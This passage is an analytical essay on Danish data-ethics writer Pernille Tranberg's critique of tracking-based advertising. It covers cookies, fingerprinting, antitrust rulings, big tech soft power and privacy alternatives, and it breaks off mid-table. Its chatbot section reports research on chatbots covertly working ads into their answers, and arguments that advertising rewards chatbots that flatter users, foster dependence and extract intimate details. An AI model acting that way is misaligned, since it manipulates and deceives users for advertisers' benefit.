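# Pernille Tranberg's critique of surveillance business models and big tech data practices

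## Who is Pernille Tranberg, and what business model does she criticise?

Pernille Tranberg is a Danish journalist, author and speaker on data ethics. She and her co-author Gry Hasselbalch use "data ethics" to mean handling data in ways that go beyond legal compliance and leave people in control of their data. In 2015 they helped found DataEthics.eu, a think tank based in Denmark.

Tranberg criticises the data-driven business model, in which a company offers a search engine, a social network or an app free or cheaply and makes money from the personal data its users generate, mainly through advertising. In *Data Ethics – The New Competitive Advantage*, Hasselbalch and Tranberg (2016) explain how this model developed and argue that it has made tracking the default, so that companies follow people online unless those people take steps to prevent it. They do not object to large-scale data analysis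 itself. For example, they approve of how Vestas, the Danish wind turbine maker, uses 15 years of wind and weather data to decide where turbines should stand.

### Career and publications

Tranberg earned a business diploma in 1988, a journalism degree in Aarhus in 1994 and a master's at Columbia University in New York in 1995, according to *Pernille Tranberg*, her profile at the think tank DataEthics.eu. She was a technology and investigative reporter at the daily *Politiken* from 1996 to 2005, editor-in-chief of the consumer magazine *TÆNK* until 2009, and head of editorial development at the newspaper group Berlingske Media until 2013. After a year as a journalistic fellow at the University of Southern Denmark, she was a special consultant to the Danish Business Authority in 2014 and 2015. She worked there on "sustainable big data", according to *Pernille Tranberg*, her author page at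 the policy journal Internet Policy Review.

Tranberg was more optimistic about the internet early on. Her book *Noget i Nettet* ("Something in the Web"), published in 1996 or 1997 depending on the biography, covered the internet's many possibilities. By 2009 she was writing *De Overvågede* ("The Surveilled"). In 2012 she and the German magazine correspondent Steffan Heuer published *Fake It*, a guide to "digital self-defence" that advises people to use pseudonyms and invented details online so that companies cannot assemble a true picture of them. The two presented it at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in 2013. SXSW's programme entry, *Fake It! Your Guide to Digital Self Defense*, says that Tranberg was on Facebook under a false name. She gave a TEDx talk in Oxford on the same theme that year.

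She met Hasselbalch in 2013. Both were looking into young people's privacy on social media, and they ran "crypto parties" to teach children and teachers how to protect it, according to DataEthics.eu's page about the book, *Data Ethics*. While writing the book, they founded the think tank DataEthics.eu with Birgitte Kofod Olsen, a lawyer with a doctorate in data protection and biometrics. DataEthics.eu's *About* page gives the founding date as August 2015. A conference biography, Privacy Conference 2018's *Pernille Tranberg*, lists Catrine Byrne Søndergaard as a fourth founder, but the think tank says she joined in 2017. The team works largely unpaid. It has taken grants from the Open Society Foundations and from Luminate, part of the Omidyar Group, and refuses sponsorship from Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft.

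From 2022 to 2024, Tranberg sat on the Danish government's expert group on big tech and wrote two columns a month for *Politiken*, according to PublicSpaces' conference biography, *Pernille Tranberg*. More recently, she has advised on digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology companies, according to MyData's *Pernille Tranberg*.

### Which texts are hers

Much of the work Tranberg is known for is joint. She co-wrote *Data Ethics* with Hasselbalch and *Fake It* with Heuer. She and Hasselbalch also co-wrote an article about data monopolies for the website openDemocracy in December 2016, which DataEthics.eu includes in its *Press Coverage* list.

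Texts on the think tank's website cannot be assumed to be Tranberg's, because many people write for it. Ridgway (2023) wrote *How Google's Motto 'Don't Be Evil' Disappeared* as a guest contributor. Other texts have no byline, including DataEthics.eu's *Why Digital Selfdefense For Individuals is essential*, a first-person chapter translated from the Danish book *Eksponeret*. The chapter covers Tranberg's usual topics, but the think tank lists *Eksponeret* among Olsen's books, so the chapter cannot safely be attributed to Tranberg. An unnamed member of the government's expert group wrote DataEthics.eu's *The Concrete Advice We Gave The Government on Big Tech*, about the group's report of December 2024. Tranberg was a member of the group and took the accompanying photograph, so she is probably the author, though nothing on the post confirms it.

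The texts that are certainly Tranberg's alone are less substantial. They include slides from two talks, *Dataetik* (2017, in Danish) and *Transhumanism* (undated). Her profile also lists no co-author for her 2021 book, *A Data Democracy Comes With Individual Data Control*. In the *Transhumanism* slides, she wants governments to enforce competition law and the GDPR (the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018), companies to give users control over their data, and individuals to learn digital self-defence. *Data Ethics*, a joint work, divides responsibility among regulators, businesses and individuals in the same way, so much of its argument is plainly her own position.

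### How the business model developed

Hasselbalch and Tranberg begin with Tripod.com, a 1990s web company that employed Ethan Zuckerman, who later worked at MIT. Tripod tried subscriptions, shared user payments and selling T-shirts. It ended up analysing its users' personal web pages to target advertisements at them, because that was the easiest plan to sell to investors.

Online news sites, meanwhile, relied on banner advertisements for income. They could offer advertisers an audience by region, such as "people North of London", which required knowing very little about anyone. Google could also match those people with their interests, because it stored and categorised their searches.

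The book presents Google's AdWords as a single model covering two kinds of advertising, with little discussion of the difference between them. An advertisement for boots shown beside a search for boots needs no record of the person searching. It is close to contextual advertising, which advertisers choose to fit the content of a page. An advertisement for boots shown a week later because of a stored search is targeted advertising, which depends on a profile of past behaviour, traits or contacts. The criticism of tracking applies only to targeted advertising.

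Facebook added identity by requiring users to sign in under their real names. Users also brought their friends with them, so the company could connect interests and demographics to actual people and their social ties. Advertisers could now target single, heterosexual men who owned a caravan and drank red wine. However, Hasselbalch and Tranberg claim, citing Facebook's own figures, that at least 20% of account holders used some other name.

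The main tool for gathering all this was the cookie, a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise it later. Some cookies are harmless and save a password or the contents of a shopping basket. A third-party cookie belongs to a company other than the one whose site the person is visiting. If that company has code on thousands of sites, it can recognise the same browser on all of them.

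As people began to block cookies, companies turned to device fingerprinting. A laptop's screen size, time zone, installed fonts and applications are each ordinary, but the combination can be rare enough to identify the machine without storing a file on it. Phones then supplied location and, where the owner had granted an app permission, contacts, photographs and messages. Web addresses can also identify people. The *Eksponeret* chapter describes a demonstration in Denmark in late 2017 by Marc Al-Hames, head of the German browser company Cliqz, who took three addresses from browsing data on open sale. One seemed to contain a username for a medical site, another led to a clinic's administration page, and the last held an ID number from a Munich bank. Because one person had visited all three, that person was easy to identify. Al-Hames estimated that identifying someone usually takes between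 three and nine addresses. His estimate deserves some caution because he was selling a browser that protected against this, but the demonstration did not depend on it.

*Data Ethics* gives two reasons why companies collect so much data. Cloud computing made it cheaper to store data than to delete it, and companies believe that any data might prove valuable later, a belief the book compares to a religion. The book doesn't claim that anyone planned this. Erik Huizer, a Dutch internet pioneer, told the authors in a 2015 interview that "nothing went wrong intentionally". People gave information in one setting, and somebody else then thought of combining it with data from another.

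### One reader, from page visit to advertisement

The *Eksponeret* chapter opens with a woman who wanted to know how Facebook had found out that her mother had Alzheimer's disease. She had never mentioned it there, but she had googled the disease or visited the Alzheimer's website. We can follow her story from the visit onwards if we fill in the parts she could not see.

When she opens the free page, the patient association that runs the site learns that someone at her internet address requested it. The page also contains code from other companies, perhaps Facebook, Google and many advertising networks, so her browser contacts them too.

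Each of those companies can now log the visit. *The Rise of Surveillance Capitalism*, a textbook chapter from Open Education Alberta, reproduces the kind of entry an advertising server makes. It records the time, numbers identifying the advertising slot and the advertisement, a user ID, an internet address and the page the request came from, but not her name. If the association rents out space through Google's AdSense service, it earns some money from the advertisements. Otherwise, it may have accepted the code in return for a free tool.

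Unlike most of the others, Facebook can link the visit to a named person, because she has an account and logs in from the same browser. It can then add the visit to what it already knows about her age, town and friends. Facebook can now guess that she has some interest in Alzheimer's, but it does not know that her mother is ill, since she might be a nurse.

A company that sells home care, for example, can then describe to Facebook the sort of person it wants to reach and pay to show them an advertisement. The company need not receive her name or browsing history, and it learns who she is only if she responds. The advertisement appears among her friends' posts. She pays nothing, and Facebook earns money from selling the advertisement. The association gets none of that money, even though the visit to its page made the sale possible.

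If the advertisement had appeared on a news site instead, Google might well have collected the advertiser's payment and passed part of it on to the site. The Danish business ministry (Erhvervsministeriet, 2024) told parliament that an official analysis had found Google in a unique position along the whole supply chain for online advertising. Access to users' data also makes the advertising space on Google's own platforms more valuable.

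The anecdote is a good illustration of how targeted advertising can work, but it is weak evidence of what happened in this case. Nobody inspected Facebook's records, and an advertiser could have reached a middle-aged woman with dementia-related ads by choosing her age group alone.

### Data as payment

Hasselbalch and Tranberg write that users pay "an invisible price" in this exchange. The idea also appears in Tranberg's earlier book with Heuer, *Fake It*, which its publisher describes with the words "You pay with your personal data".

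Comparing personal data to money helps challenge the claim that online services are "free", but the comparison is loose. Someone who pays with money knows the amount and can spend each coin only once. The woman on the Alzheimer's page saw no price, and several companies can use the record of her visit repeatedly. The authors partly concede this when they contrast the web with a flea market, where buyer and seller can at least bargain.

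Their most interesting case is a business customer, a company that uses the free version of Google Analytics to get statistics about visitors to its website. They write that the company pays with customer data, or more exactly with its own control over that data. If the patient association used the service, it would get the statistics and Google would get data about the visitors. The visitors would supply the data but the association would receive the free service, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a customer choosing to pay in data.

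A company can do all of this without selling the data itself. Facebook and Google mainly sell advertisers access to people, while data brokers such as Acxiom and Experian trade in the profiles. *Data Ethics* groups them together as "data giants", which fits the size of their archives but obscures the difference in who ends up with the data. However, the Danish government's expert group on big tech noted examples of big tech companies' data going to third parties for money in *Democratic Control Over Big Tech Business Models* (2023). The group's eleven members, including Tranberg, wrote the report jointly. It also describes the model more broadly, as depending on capturing users' time and attention as well as their data.

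### Tracking by default and data ethics

"Tracking by default" means that the web's infrastructure collects and stores a person's data unless that person intervenes. Blocking tools have existed for years, and anyone may install one, but Hasselbalch and Tranberg object that the burden falls on the person who wants to be left alone.

A 2017 change to Apple's Safari browser suggests how much default settings matter. Apple set Safari, which had about 15% of the browser market, to block tracking cookies by default. Within three months, according to the *Eksponeret* chapter, the change had led the advertising company Criteo to cut its earnings forecast by 22%.

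European rules on data protection and cookies require consent before a company collects anything, so the legal default is no collection. But the expert group said that people could use big tech services only by accepting the terms or the cookies, and that they struggled to understand what they were accepting. Where refusing means going without the service, data collection is still the default in practice.

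Hasselbalch and Tranberg judge these practices by the standard of data ethics. They say an ethical company follows the spirit of data protection law as well as its letter. It processes only the data it needs and is open about how it uses them. It may also practise privacy by design, which means building a service with privacy as its starting point and default setting. They suggest managers ask themselves two questions: would I accept this as a consumer, and do I want my children to grow up with it? Answers will vary between managers, and Hasselbalch and Tranberg admit that no single solution fits every dilemma. As their title suggests, they also predict that data ethics will become profitable, as environmental responsibility did, but faster.

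The think tank calls their book the first to use the term "data ethics" and describe it in detail, though this is a promotional claim from the book's own page. Others have since adopted the term. Hasselbalch (2020) complained of "a lot of confusion" about its roots and history. In *Making sense of data ethics*, a study of European policymaking that she wrote without Tranberg, she concluded that the term had no shared definition. A ministry or company that professes data ethics may therefore mean something much weaker than individual control over data, the part Tranberg cares about most.

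## What harm does she say the model does, and how strong is her evidence?

Tranberg and her co-authors accuse Google, Facebook and similar companies of taking away people's control over their data, gaining too much market power and buying goodwill in public life. A colleague at DataEthics.eu has extended the criticism to AI chatbots. The accusation about market power is the best supported, at least against Google. There is good evidence of who paid whom to gain goodwill, but the evidence of what the money achieved is much weaker. The most famous example of people losing control over their data is one of the weakest.

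### Loss of control over personal data

That example concerns Target, an American discount chain. In *Data Ethics*, Hasselbalch and Tranberg write that Target developed an algorithm in 2011 that could identify pregnant customers and estimate their due dates. The chain then sent these customers advertisements for baby products, and sales of products for pregnant women rose by up to 30%. A furious father, unaware that his 16-year-old daughter was pregnant, came into a store to complain that Target was sending her these advertisements.

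The book's only source for this is Charles Duhigg's 2012 *New York Times* article "How Companies Learn Your Secrets". Duhigg got the anecdote from one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation, and he identified neither the father nor the daughter. Even if every detail is true, the story doesn't show how accurate the algorithm was. Target may have sent the same advertisements to many women who were not pregnant, and nobody would have written about them. The 30% figure doesn't show how much the algorithm increased sales, because the book doesn't estimate what sales would have been without it.

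The book has better evidence on data brokers. In 2013 Pam Dixon, director of the World Privacy Forum, testified publicly to a US Senate committee that brokers were selling lists of cancer patients, rape victims and alcoholics. This harm doesn't depend on clever prediction, since a rape victim has lost control of an intimate fact as soon as her name is on such a list.

Stored data can also leak. Thieves later took data on up to 70 million Target customers. In Denmark, an IBM employee working on systems for the payment company Nets texted details of celebrities' card purchases to the gossip magazine *Se & Hør*, whose publisher reportedly lost more than €4 million because of the scandal. These harms are real, but any company with sensitive records runs this risk, including Nets, which handled payments and did not depend on advertising. The data-driven business model adds to the risk by encouraging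 companies to keep far more records than they need.

The book's evidence is weaker on prices and opportunities. It states that airlines, car rental agencies and bookshops set prices using data from cookies, but cites no study that measured this. It also mentions American prisons that use algorithms to predict reoffending, and employers that check whether applicants' social media history fits the company culture. These decisions matter far more to people than an advertisement does, but advertising doesn't pay for either of them. Hasselbalch and Tranberg draw on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who argues that people cannot find out how hidden algorithms use their data. If he is right, evidence of unfair prices should be scarce, but that scarcity isn't a reason to believe the prices are unfair.

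A defender of targeted advertising can reasonably answer one of the book's complaints, about advertisements for boots that follow people around the web after they have bought a pair, by saying that most profiles only decide which advertisement somebody sees, so a wrong guess does little harm. This defence doesn't work for the brokers' lists, because a broker can't control what a buyer does with a list once it is sold.

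### Market power and the news media

Hasselbalch and Tranberg set out their argument about monopoly in *The Free Space for Data Monopolies in Europe is shrinking* (2016), a DataEthics.eu article that openDemocracy published first. They begin with Nettby, a Norwegian social network that had more than 800,000 users and nine employees and closed in 2010. Hyves in the Netherlands, which had over 10 million users at its peak, closed in 2013, and Denmark's Arto closed in 2016.

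The article attributes the success of Silicon Valley companies partly to greater innovation, but more to weak enforcement. It argues that European companies could never have asked for consent as loosely as Facebook did, while disputes over jurisdiction and special deals on data transfers let American companies operate freely in Europe. For example, Norwegian schools blocked Nettby, a Norwegian social network, but never Facebook.

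Uneven enforcement may well have helped Facebook, but the article doesn't show that it was decisive. Myspace, which was also American, lost to Facebook too. The authors' own book says this happened because anyone could view a Myspace profile, while Facebook offered private ones, and users moved to services they thought they could trust. People also tend to join whichever network their friends are on, which would favour the largest one under any set of rules.

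In DataEthics.eu's *Techlash* (2019), which she wrote alone, Tranberg says Google's main scandal is that it invented the business model of tracking people and making money from the details. She writes that Google's founders hated advertising, but that the company turned to it in 2001 when the dotcom crisis left it desperate for income. Google first matched advertisements to the search topic, and later to what it knew about the person searching. She then lists ten reasons Google was losing credibility, including low taxes, military AI and a €4.3 billion EU penalty for abusing the dominance of its Android phone system.

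Her evidence for the harms she lists is uneven. She claims that Google is one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, but the link she cites leads to a Bloomberg story about Apple's apps. She also predicted a "Googlash" in 2019, while reporting that Google's revenues were still rising.

But later rulings have largely supported her on competition. The EU's General Court upheld most of the Android penalty in 2022, cutting it to about €4.1 billion. In August 2024 the US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In April 2025 another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that the company had illegally monopolised two markets for the technology that websites use to sell advertising space. The European Commission fined Google a further €2.95 billion that September for favouring its own advertising technology.

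The record on Meta, Facebook's parent company, is more mixed. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their personal data for advertising. But in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the US government's claim that Meta holds an illegal monopoly in social networking, partly because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The losing side could appeal against each of these decisions from 2024 and 2025, so they may not be final.

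The Meta fine comes closest to Tranberg's complaint, because it is about control over data. Mehta's ruling was mainly about Google's payments to Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. But he later ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, which suggests he thought the data gave Google an advantage.

Hasselbalch and Tranberg also say that Google and Facebook took most of the advertising income and left news media to compete for the rest. Oehlenschlager and Tranberg (2023), in *Big Tech Soft Power Danmark*, cite figures from the Danish media association showing that Google had 47% of digital advertising revenue in Denmark in 2021 and Facebook had 17%. These figures show that the two companies dominate the market, but they don't measure how much newspapers lost, because some advertisers, such as a plumber who buys search advertisements, might never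 have advertised in a newspaper. Their report also notes that Danish media depend less on advertising than American media do, because they have subscribers and state support.

### The case for targeted advertising

Advertising lets people use a search engine or social network whatever their income. The Media Online (2026) argues that a small group of subscribers cannot cover the cost of ChatGPT for everyone forever, and that advertising could help keep it affordable as the digital divide between rich and poor countries widens. Hasselbalch and Tranberg partly concede this when they predict that privacy will at first be "for the elite", meaning those who can pay for it. They expect prices to fall later, as they did for environmentally friendly products.

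However, this is a defence of advertising in general. Television advertising paid for free programmes without profiling viewers, and by Tranberg's account Google's early advertisements needed only the search topic. Defenders of tracking would have to show that free services need the extra money that profiles bring in.

The argument about small firms is more specific to targeting. A shop selling equipment for left-handed cooks would waste most of its money on a national newspaper advertisement, but it might afford to reach a few thousand likely buyers. There is demand for this kind of marketing. Google told Oehlenschlager and Tranberg that about 1,000 businesses and students attended its digital workshops in the Danish town of Næstved in 2021, and the head of the local business association said that companies had asked for such training. Neither statement shows whether advertising based on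 profiles brings in customers more cheaply than other online advertising.

*Data Ethics* questions whether advertisers get value for money. It reports that computer programs may generate over 60% of web traffic and that companies waste 90% of their online advertising budgets. That would be a terrible deal for small firms, but the book's source is a 2015 blog post, which is weak evidence for such a large claim.

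### Buying goodwill

The 2023 report is about "soft power", influence that works through culture and relationships instead of open pressure. Tranberg's co-author, Mie Oehlenschlager, is an independent adviser on technology and ethics who sat with her on the government's expert group. They combined desk research with a long series of interviews, and almost all the interviewees appear by name and approved their quotations. They call the result a first dig, not a systematic survey, so we can't infer from it how common any of the practices are.

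Five Danish foundations funded the work with a total of DKK 245,000. Of this, DKK 110,000 came from Jyllands-Postens Fond and Politikens Fond, which are tied to two national newspapers that compete with Google and Facebook for advertising. The authors disclose this and take no money from big tech. The newspaper funding is the kind of interest they look for in others, though it doesn't make their findings wrong.

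They identify six trends. Companies win the approval of public authorities, present their products as basic infrastructure, build friendly relationships, speak through organisations with neutral-sounding names, promote themselves as ethical and court the young. The sums they found vary enormously:

| Recipient | Company | Amount (DKK) |
|---|---|---|
| University of Copenhagen, quantum research | Microsoft | At least 100 million since 2017 |
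| Schools, council departments and associations in Odense | Meta | At least 10 million |
| Aarhus University, eight projects | Google | 4.2 million |
| Ungdomsbureauet, a youth organisation | Meta | 1 million |
| TjekDet, a fact-checking outlet | Google | 400,000 |
| Nye Medier, an association of small news outlets, for its 2022 festival | Google | 200,000 |

Meta, which has a data centre in Odense, made gifts there to recipients including a billiards club and a school that bought 40 virtual reality headsets.

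Apart from the quantum project, the universities received little. Four of Denmark's eight universities found no grants from Google, Meta or Microsoft in the years they checked, although their records don't cover every private agreement. The University of Copenhagen had published 54 papers with Microsoft and 42 with Google, out of more than 68,000. The authors conclude that big tech's support for Danish research is still fairly small. Their main complaint is that nobody has a full overview of it.

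Their best evidence of influence comes from Næstved, where someone on the receiving end describes its effect. From 2012 Google ran free courses for small companies around Denmark, covering tools such as Google Analytics, with the Danish Business Authority as a partner. The head of Næstved's business association said the authority's involvement removed some concerns about whether everything was legal. That reassurance turned out to be misplaced, because in 2022 the Danish data protection agency declared that using Google Analytics was unlawful unless companies took extra precautions. The following February, the same association held a free workshop on life after Google Analytics.

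The case of Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist at Aarhus University, is harder to interpret. In January 2022 he told a parliamentary hearing that misinformation on social media was less common than people thought. He didn't mention that Facebook had given him DKK 863,000 for another project. After the newspaper *Berlingske* reported this, he returned the money unused and decided not to accept any more industry funding. But he stood by his findings, and pointed out that traditional media compete with social media and so have their own interest in criticising them. He thinks companies gain less by steering research than by drawing researchers into their networks and using their knowledge.

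Other recipients were less troubled. Peter Krogstrup, who led the quantum project, called it a huge bonus for society. Anne Sofie Christensen-Dalsgaard of Nye Medier said that Google never interferes. Ungdomsbureauet declined to be interviewed. It had published a report warning against making people ashamed of loving technology, but did not state in the report that Meta had paid for it.

The report includes the companies' replies. Google said outside experts chose the content of its courses, and that about 75% of the roughly 3,000 unemployed people it had trained found work within a month, though not always full-time. Martin Ruby, Meta's policy chief for the Nordic region, said knowing people helps him find the right person to talk to, but he still needs good arguments.

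Microsoft's policy director, Mikael Ekman, replied that his company does not make its money from advertising or profiling. His reply exposes a gap in Tranberg's wider argument. Microsoft made the largest contribution in the report, so a company evidently doesn't need to depend on tracking for income to want public goodwill. Soft power seems to result from size and the threat of regulation, and would probably continue under a different business model.

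### Advertising in AI chatbots

Tranberg does not appear to have published anything specifically on advertising in chatbots, although one of her many newspaper columns may cover it. In the 2023 report, she and Oehlenschlager say Denmark may now have a chance to do better with AI than it did with social media, which it was slow to regulate.

The most direct argument from her think tank, DataEthics.eu, is Hinnerk Frech's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us Into Toxic Relationships* (2025). Frech argues that chatbots pose as friends and helpers while their owners use them to collect data for more accurate advertising profiles. ChatGPT carried no advertisements when he wrote this in August 2025.

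That changed within months, when OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements on American users of ChatGPT's free version and its $8-a-month tier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the mix of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). But internal documents had since projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements clearly, separate them from the chatbot's answers and keep them away from sensitive or regulated topics.

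OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT began on 9 February for logged-in adults and spread to Canada, Australia and New Zealand after 26 March, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. On 7 May, OpenAI announced in *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026) that it planned to add the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea in the following weeks. It called the early results encouraging.

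NAI, an advertising industry body, gives an example from that month in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*. Somebody asked for the best self-driving cars of 2026, and a Volkswagen advertisement, marked as sponsored, appeared below the answer. An advertisement like this can be chosen from the question alone, without a profile of the user. Tranberg's objection to tracking would apply if OpenAI also chose advertisements using what people had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations, which can reveal far more than a list of visited web pages. BMJ's *Advertising to the distressed* warns that chatbot companies analyse what users write about their mental health, and that their privacy policies let them share aggregated, de-identified data with advertisers and other partners.

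A greater worry is that advertisers might influence the answers themselves. Brian Jay Tang and Kang G. Shin, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, trained chatbots to work personalised advertising into their replies and studied them. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026), they conclude that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. The study shows that this is possible, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT does it, and OpenAI says it doesn't.

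Critics doubt that such promises will last. CIPPIC argues that once most of a developer's revenue comes from advertisers, it will shape users' behavior to suit them instead of improving the product for users. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* adds that advertising rewards chatbots that flatter people, make them emotionally dependent and draw out intimate details. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* also draws a comparison with Google's advertising model. These are predictions based on incentives, but Google's move from targeting ads by search topic to targeting them by personal profile gives them some support.

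Users may accept the bargain anyway. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* concludes that the vast majority will put up with some ads in return for free use, depending on how easy the ads are to ignore and whether the answers seem unbiased. But the consultancy polled only 409 people from its own online community, and the poll ended on the day the test began, so they were mostly judging ads they had not yet seen in ChatGPT.

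Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* predicts that Google, Meta and increasingly Amazon, rather than OpenAI, will benefit most from advertising in chatbots in the near term, because they already have many users and sophisticated advertising systems. If so, chatbots would strengthen the companies that Tranberg has criticised for years.

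## What does she want instead, and have the alternatives succeeded?

Tranberg wants companies to make money without tracking people, and she expects governments, businesses and individuals all to help. In 2016 she and Hasselbalch predicted that data ethics would spread as environmentalism had, "just much faster". European law has since moved a long way toward data ethics, but the market has not. A few privacy companies have survived, while Google's and Meta's advertising revenue is still growing.

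### Who should do what

Tranberg gave the shortest version of her programme on a slide in *Transhumanism*, her undated talk for IDA, the Danish engineers' society. She argued mainly against implanting chips in people, but ended with a list of tasks. Governments should enforce the GDPR and competition law, support research into privacy by design, and decide where society's limits lie. They should also "shop green and data ethics", which means using public money to buy ethical products. Large orders from a ministry or school system could keep a small privacy company in business while consumers decide whether to buy its products.

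She asks companies to earn trust, give users control over their data and practise privacy by design. She wants individuals to demand data ethics from companies and governments, feel free to say no to new technology, and learn digital self-defence.

*Data Ethics* describes most of the techniques involved. Ad and cookie blockers stop trackers in the browser. A VPN, or virtual private network, encrypts a person's traffic and hides their internet address from the sites they visit. False names and birth dates make the user's profile inaccurate. Helen Nissenbaum, an American professor, helped create two browser add-ons. TrackMeNot hides real searches among invented ones, and AdNauseam automatically clicks on ads so that nobody can tell which ones interested the user.

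This advice is hard to reconcile with the complaint about tracking by default, which was that people shouldn't have to protect themselves. It also requires skill. Hasselbalch and Tranberg cite a 2015 survey by the security company Symantec in which nearly seven in ten people did not know how to guard against surveillance. Self-defence makes more sense as a stopgap until governments and companies do their share.

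### Privacy by design

Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy regulator, developed privacy by design in the 1990s and later set it out as seven principles. Under these principles, companies should prevent privacy problems rather than repair them, make privacy the default, build it into the design, secure data from collection to deletion, be open about their practices and put users' interests first. The most ambitious principle is that a product can offer privacy without losing any other function.

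Article 25 of the GDPR turned part of this into law. An organisation that handles personal data must build in safeguards, taking account of the cost, the available technology and the risk to people. By default, it may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. But the organisation chooses the purpose. If it chooses targeted advertising and has valid consent, Article 25 restricts the data it may use but does not forbid the advertising.

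Hasselbalch and Tranberg's best example is Vai Kai, a German company that made wooden dolls with an internet connection. They describe it in a book chapter that DataEthics also published online as *Privacy Embedded in Innovation* (2016). Its chief executive, Matas Petrikas, told them that the company had deliberately left out the microphone and the camera. Parents therefore didn't have to find a recording setting or trust a promise about recordings. The book also describes Samsung's smart TV, which took the opposite approach. In 2015 journalists found in its privacy policy that the TV could pick up conversations in the room and send them to a subcontractor, which transcribed them.

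The doll also shows the limits of Cavoukian's idea that a product can protect privacy without losing any of its other functions. A doll without a microphone can't answer a child's questions, so Vai Kai gave up that function. Petrikas was betting that enough parents would prefer such a doll, and he thought European customers' growing concern about privacy gave him an advantage.

The chapter reports two objections to privacy by design. Jaap-Henk Hoepman, who co-wrote a report on the subject for the EU's cybersecurity agency, had seen services that tracked their users heavily and still claimed the label. They could do so because the term has no universal definition. Other critics say that privacy is a social problem that technology alone cannot solve.

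Hasselbalch and Tranberg accept the second point but reply that privacy by design can also be a business philosophy that guides staff training and marketing as well as engineering. Vai Kai's decision to leave microphones out of its dolls supports them, since it took no technical skill and depended entirely on the company's values. But their reply makes Hoepman's problem worse, because it is harder for an outsider to check whether a company follows the philosophy it professes than to open a doll and look for a microphone.

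### Personal data stores

The book also has a chapter on personal data stores, services that let people keep their own data and decide who may use it. Normally a bank, a clinic and a shop each hold their own records about a customer. With a data store, the customer would hold the records and could let an insurer see one blood test for a month, then withdraw permission. Tranberg returned to the idea in 2021 with *A Data Democracy Comes With Individual Data Control*.

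Personal data stores have two main problems. A company that has read the data may have copied it, so withdrawing permission works only if the law or a contract makes the company delete its copy. A store is also of little use until many companies accept data from it, and companies have little reason to do that until many people have a store. Google and Facebook can already get the data without using one. None of these services has become a mass-market product.

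### Do people want privacy enough to pay for it?

Much of the case for the 2016 prediction rests on surveys, and Hasselbalch and Tranberg acknowledge that the answers depend on the question. In a 2015 Eurobarometer survey of 28,000 Europeans, about four in ten accepted companies using their online behaviour to tailor advertisements and content. The Danish Business Authority and the engineers' society asked Danes more specifically whether showing personalised offers was a good use of cookies. The share who said yes was 24% for offers from the site they were visiting, but only 10% for offers from other sites they had visited, with an explanation that the advertisements would follow them around. In a Norwegian survey, 27% chose targeted advertising over random advertising.

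These surveys covered different countries and offered different answer options, so wording alone can't explain the gap. The two Danish questions also describe different practices. Some people evidently don't mind a shop keeping track of what they do there but object to being tracked after they leave.

What people say is also a poor guide to what they do. The book reports a KPMG survey in which nine in ten young Britons said they would not give away their data whatever the benefits, which contradicts how many of them used social media. It also cites a 2015 University of Pennsylvania study that found Americans who knew more about data collection were more likely to trade their data for a discount. The researchers attributed this to resignation, since people who think they have already lost control may as well take the discount.

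The book misreports an experiment that should be better evidence because it used real gift cards. Hasselbalch and Tranberg write that shoppers could choose between an anonymous $10 card and a $12 card that tracked their purchases, and that those who had "advance notice" of the better privacy were five times more likely to take the anonymous one. The original paper, *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013), reports that all the shoppers learned how each card treated their names. The experiment varied which card they started with and, for shoppers who started with neither, which card they read about first.

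The researchers recruited 349 women outside two clothing shops in a mall near Pittsburgh. The main results were:

| What the shopper faced | Share ending with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Had the $10 card, could swap it for the tracked $12 card | 52.1% |
| Had neither, read about the $10 card first | 42.2% |
| Had neither, read about the $12 card first | 26.7% |
| Had the $12 card, could swap it for the anonymous $10 card | 9.7% |

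The "five times" figure comes from comparing 52.1% with 9.7%. A fifth group chose between an anonymous $12 card and a tracked $10 card, and 95.7% took the anonymous one, so the shoppers understood the offer. The effect of reading order was smaller and marginally significant.

The correct version is good evidence for the authors' point that defaults matter in tracking, but it damages another of their arguments. People who already use a free service that tracks them are in the position of the women holding the $12 card, and fewer than one in ten of those women would give up $2 for privacy. A new privacy company has to win over these people. The figure doesn't estimate the size of its market, though, because the shoppers were hiding their purchases from a few researchers rather than from advertisers.

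The book describes another experiment in which awareness did matter. When a search engine clearly showed how well each online shop protected privacy, participants paid about 5% more on average to buy from the most protective shops. Acquisti and colleagues note that participants paid no such premium when the information wasn't prominent.

### The prediction after ten years

Hasselbalch and Tranberg wrote that companies had barely begun environmental reporting two decades earlier, and that being green had since become an investor demand, a legal requirement, a thriving market and a competitive advantage. If data ethics was going to develop much faster than that, the results should be visible by now.

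The successes are clearest in law. Besides the GDPR, the EU now has the Digital Services Act, which bans online platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. Since 2021, large Danish companies have had to describe their data ethics policy in their annual reports or explain why they have none. This closely resembles the environmental reporting the authors had in mind, although a company can comply by publishing a statement and changing nothing else.

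The market has been less kind. *Data Ethics* includes more than 50 examples of ethical practice, which the authors offer as inspiration and do not endorse. Five of the companies they profiled have had very different fates:

| Company | What it offered in 2016 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Proton, then known as ProtonMail | Encrypted email | Passed 100 million accounts in 2023; a non-profit foundation became its main shareholder in 2024 |
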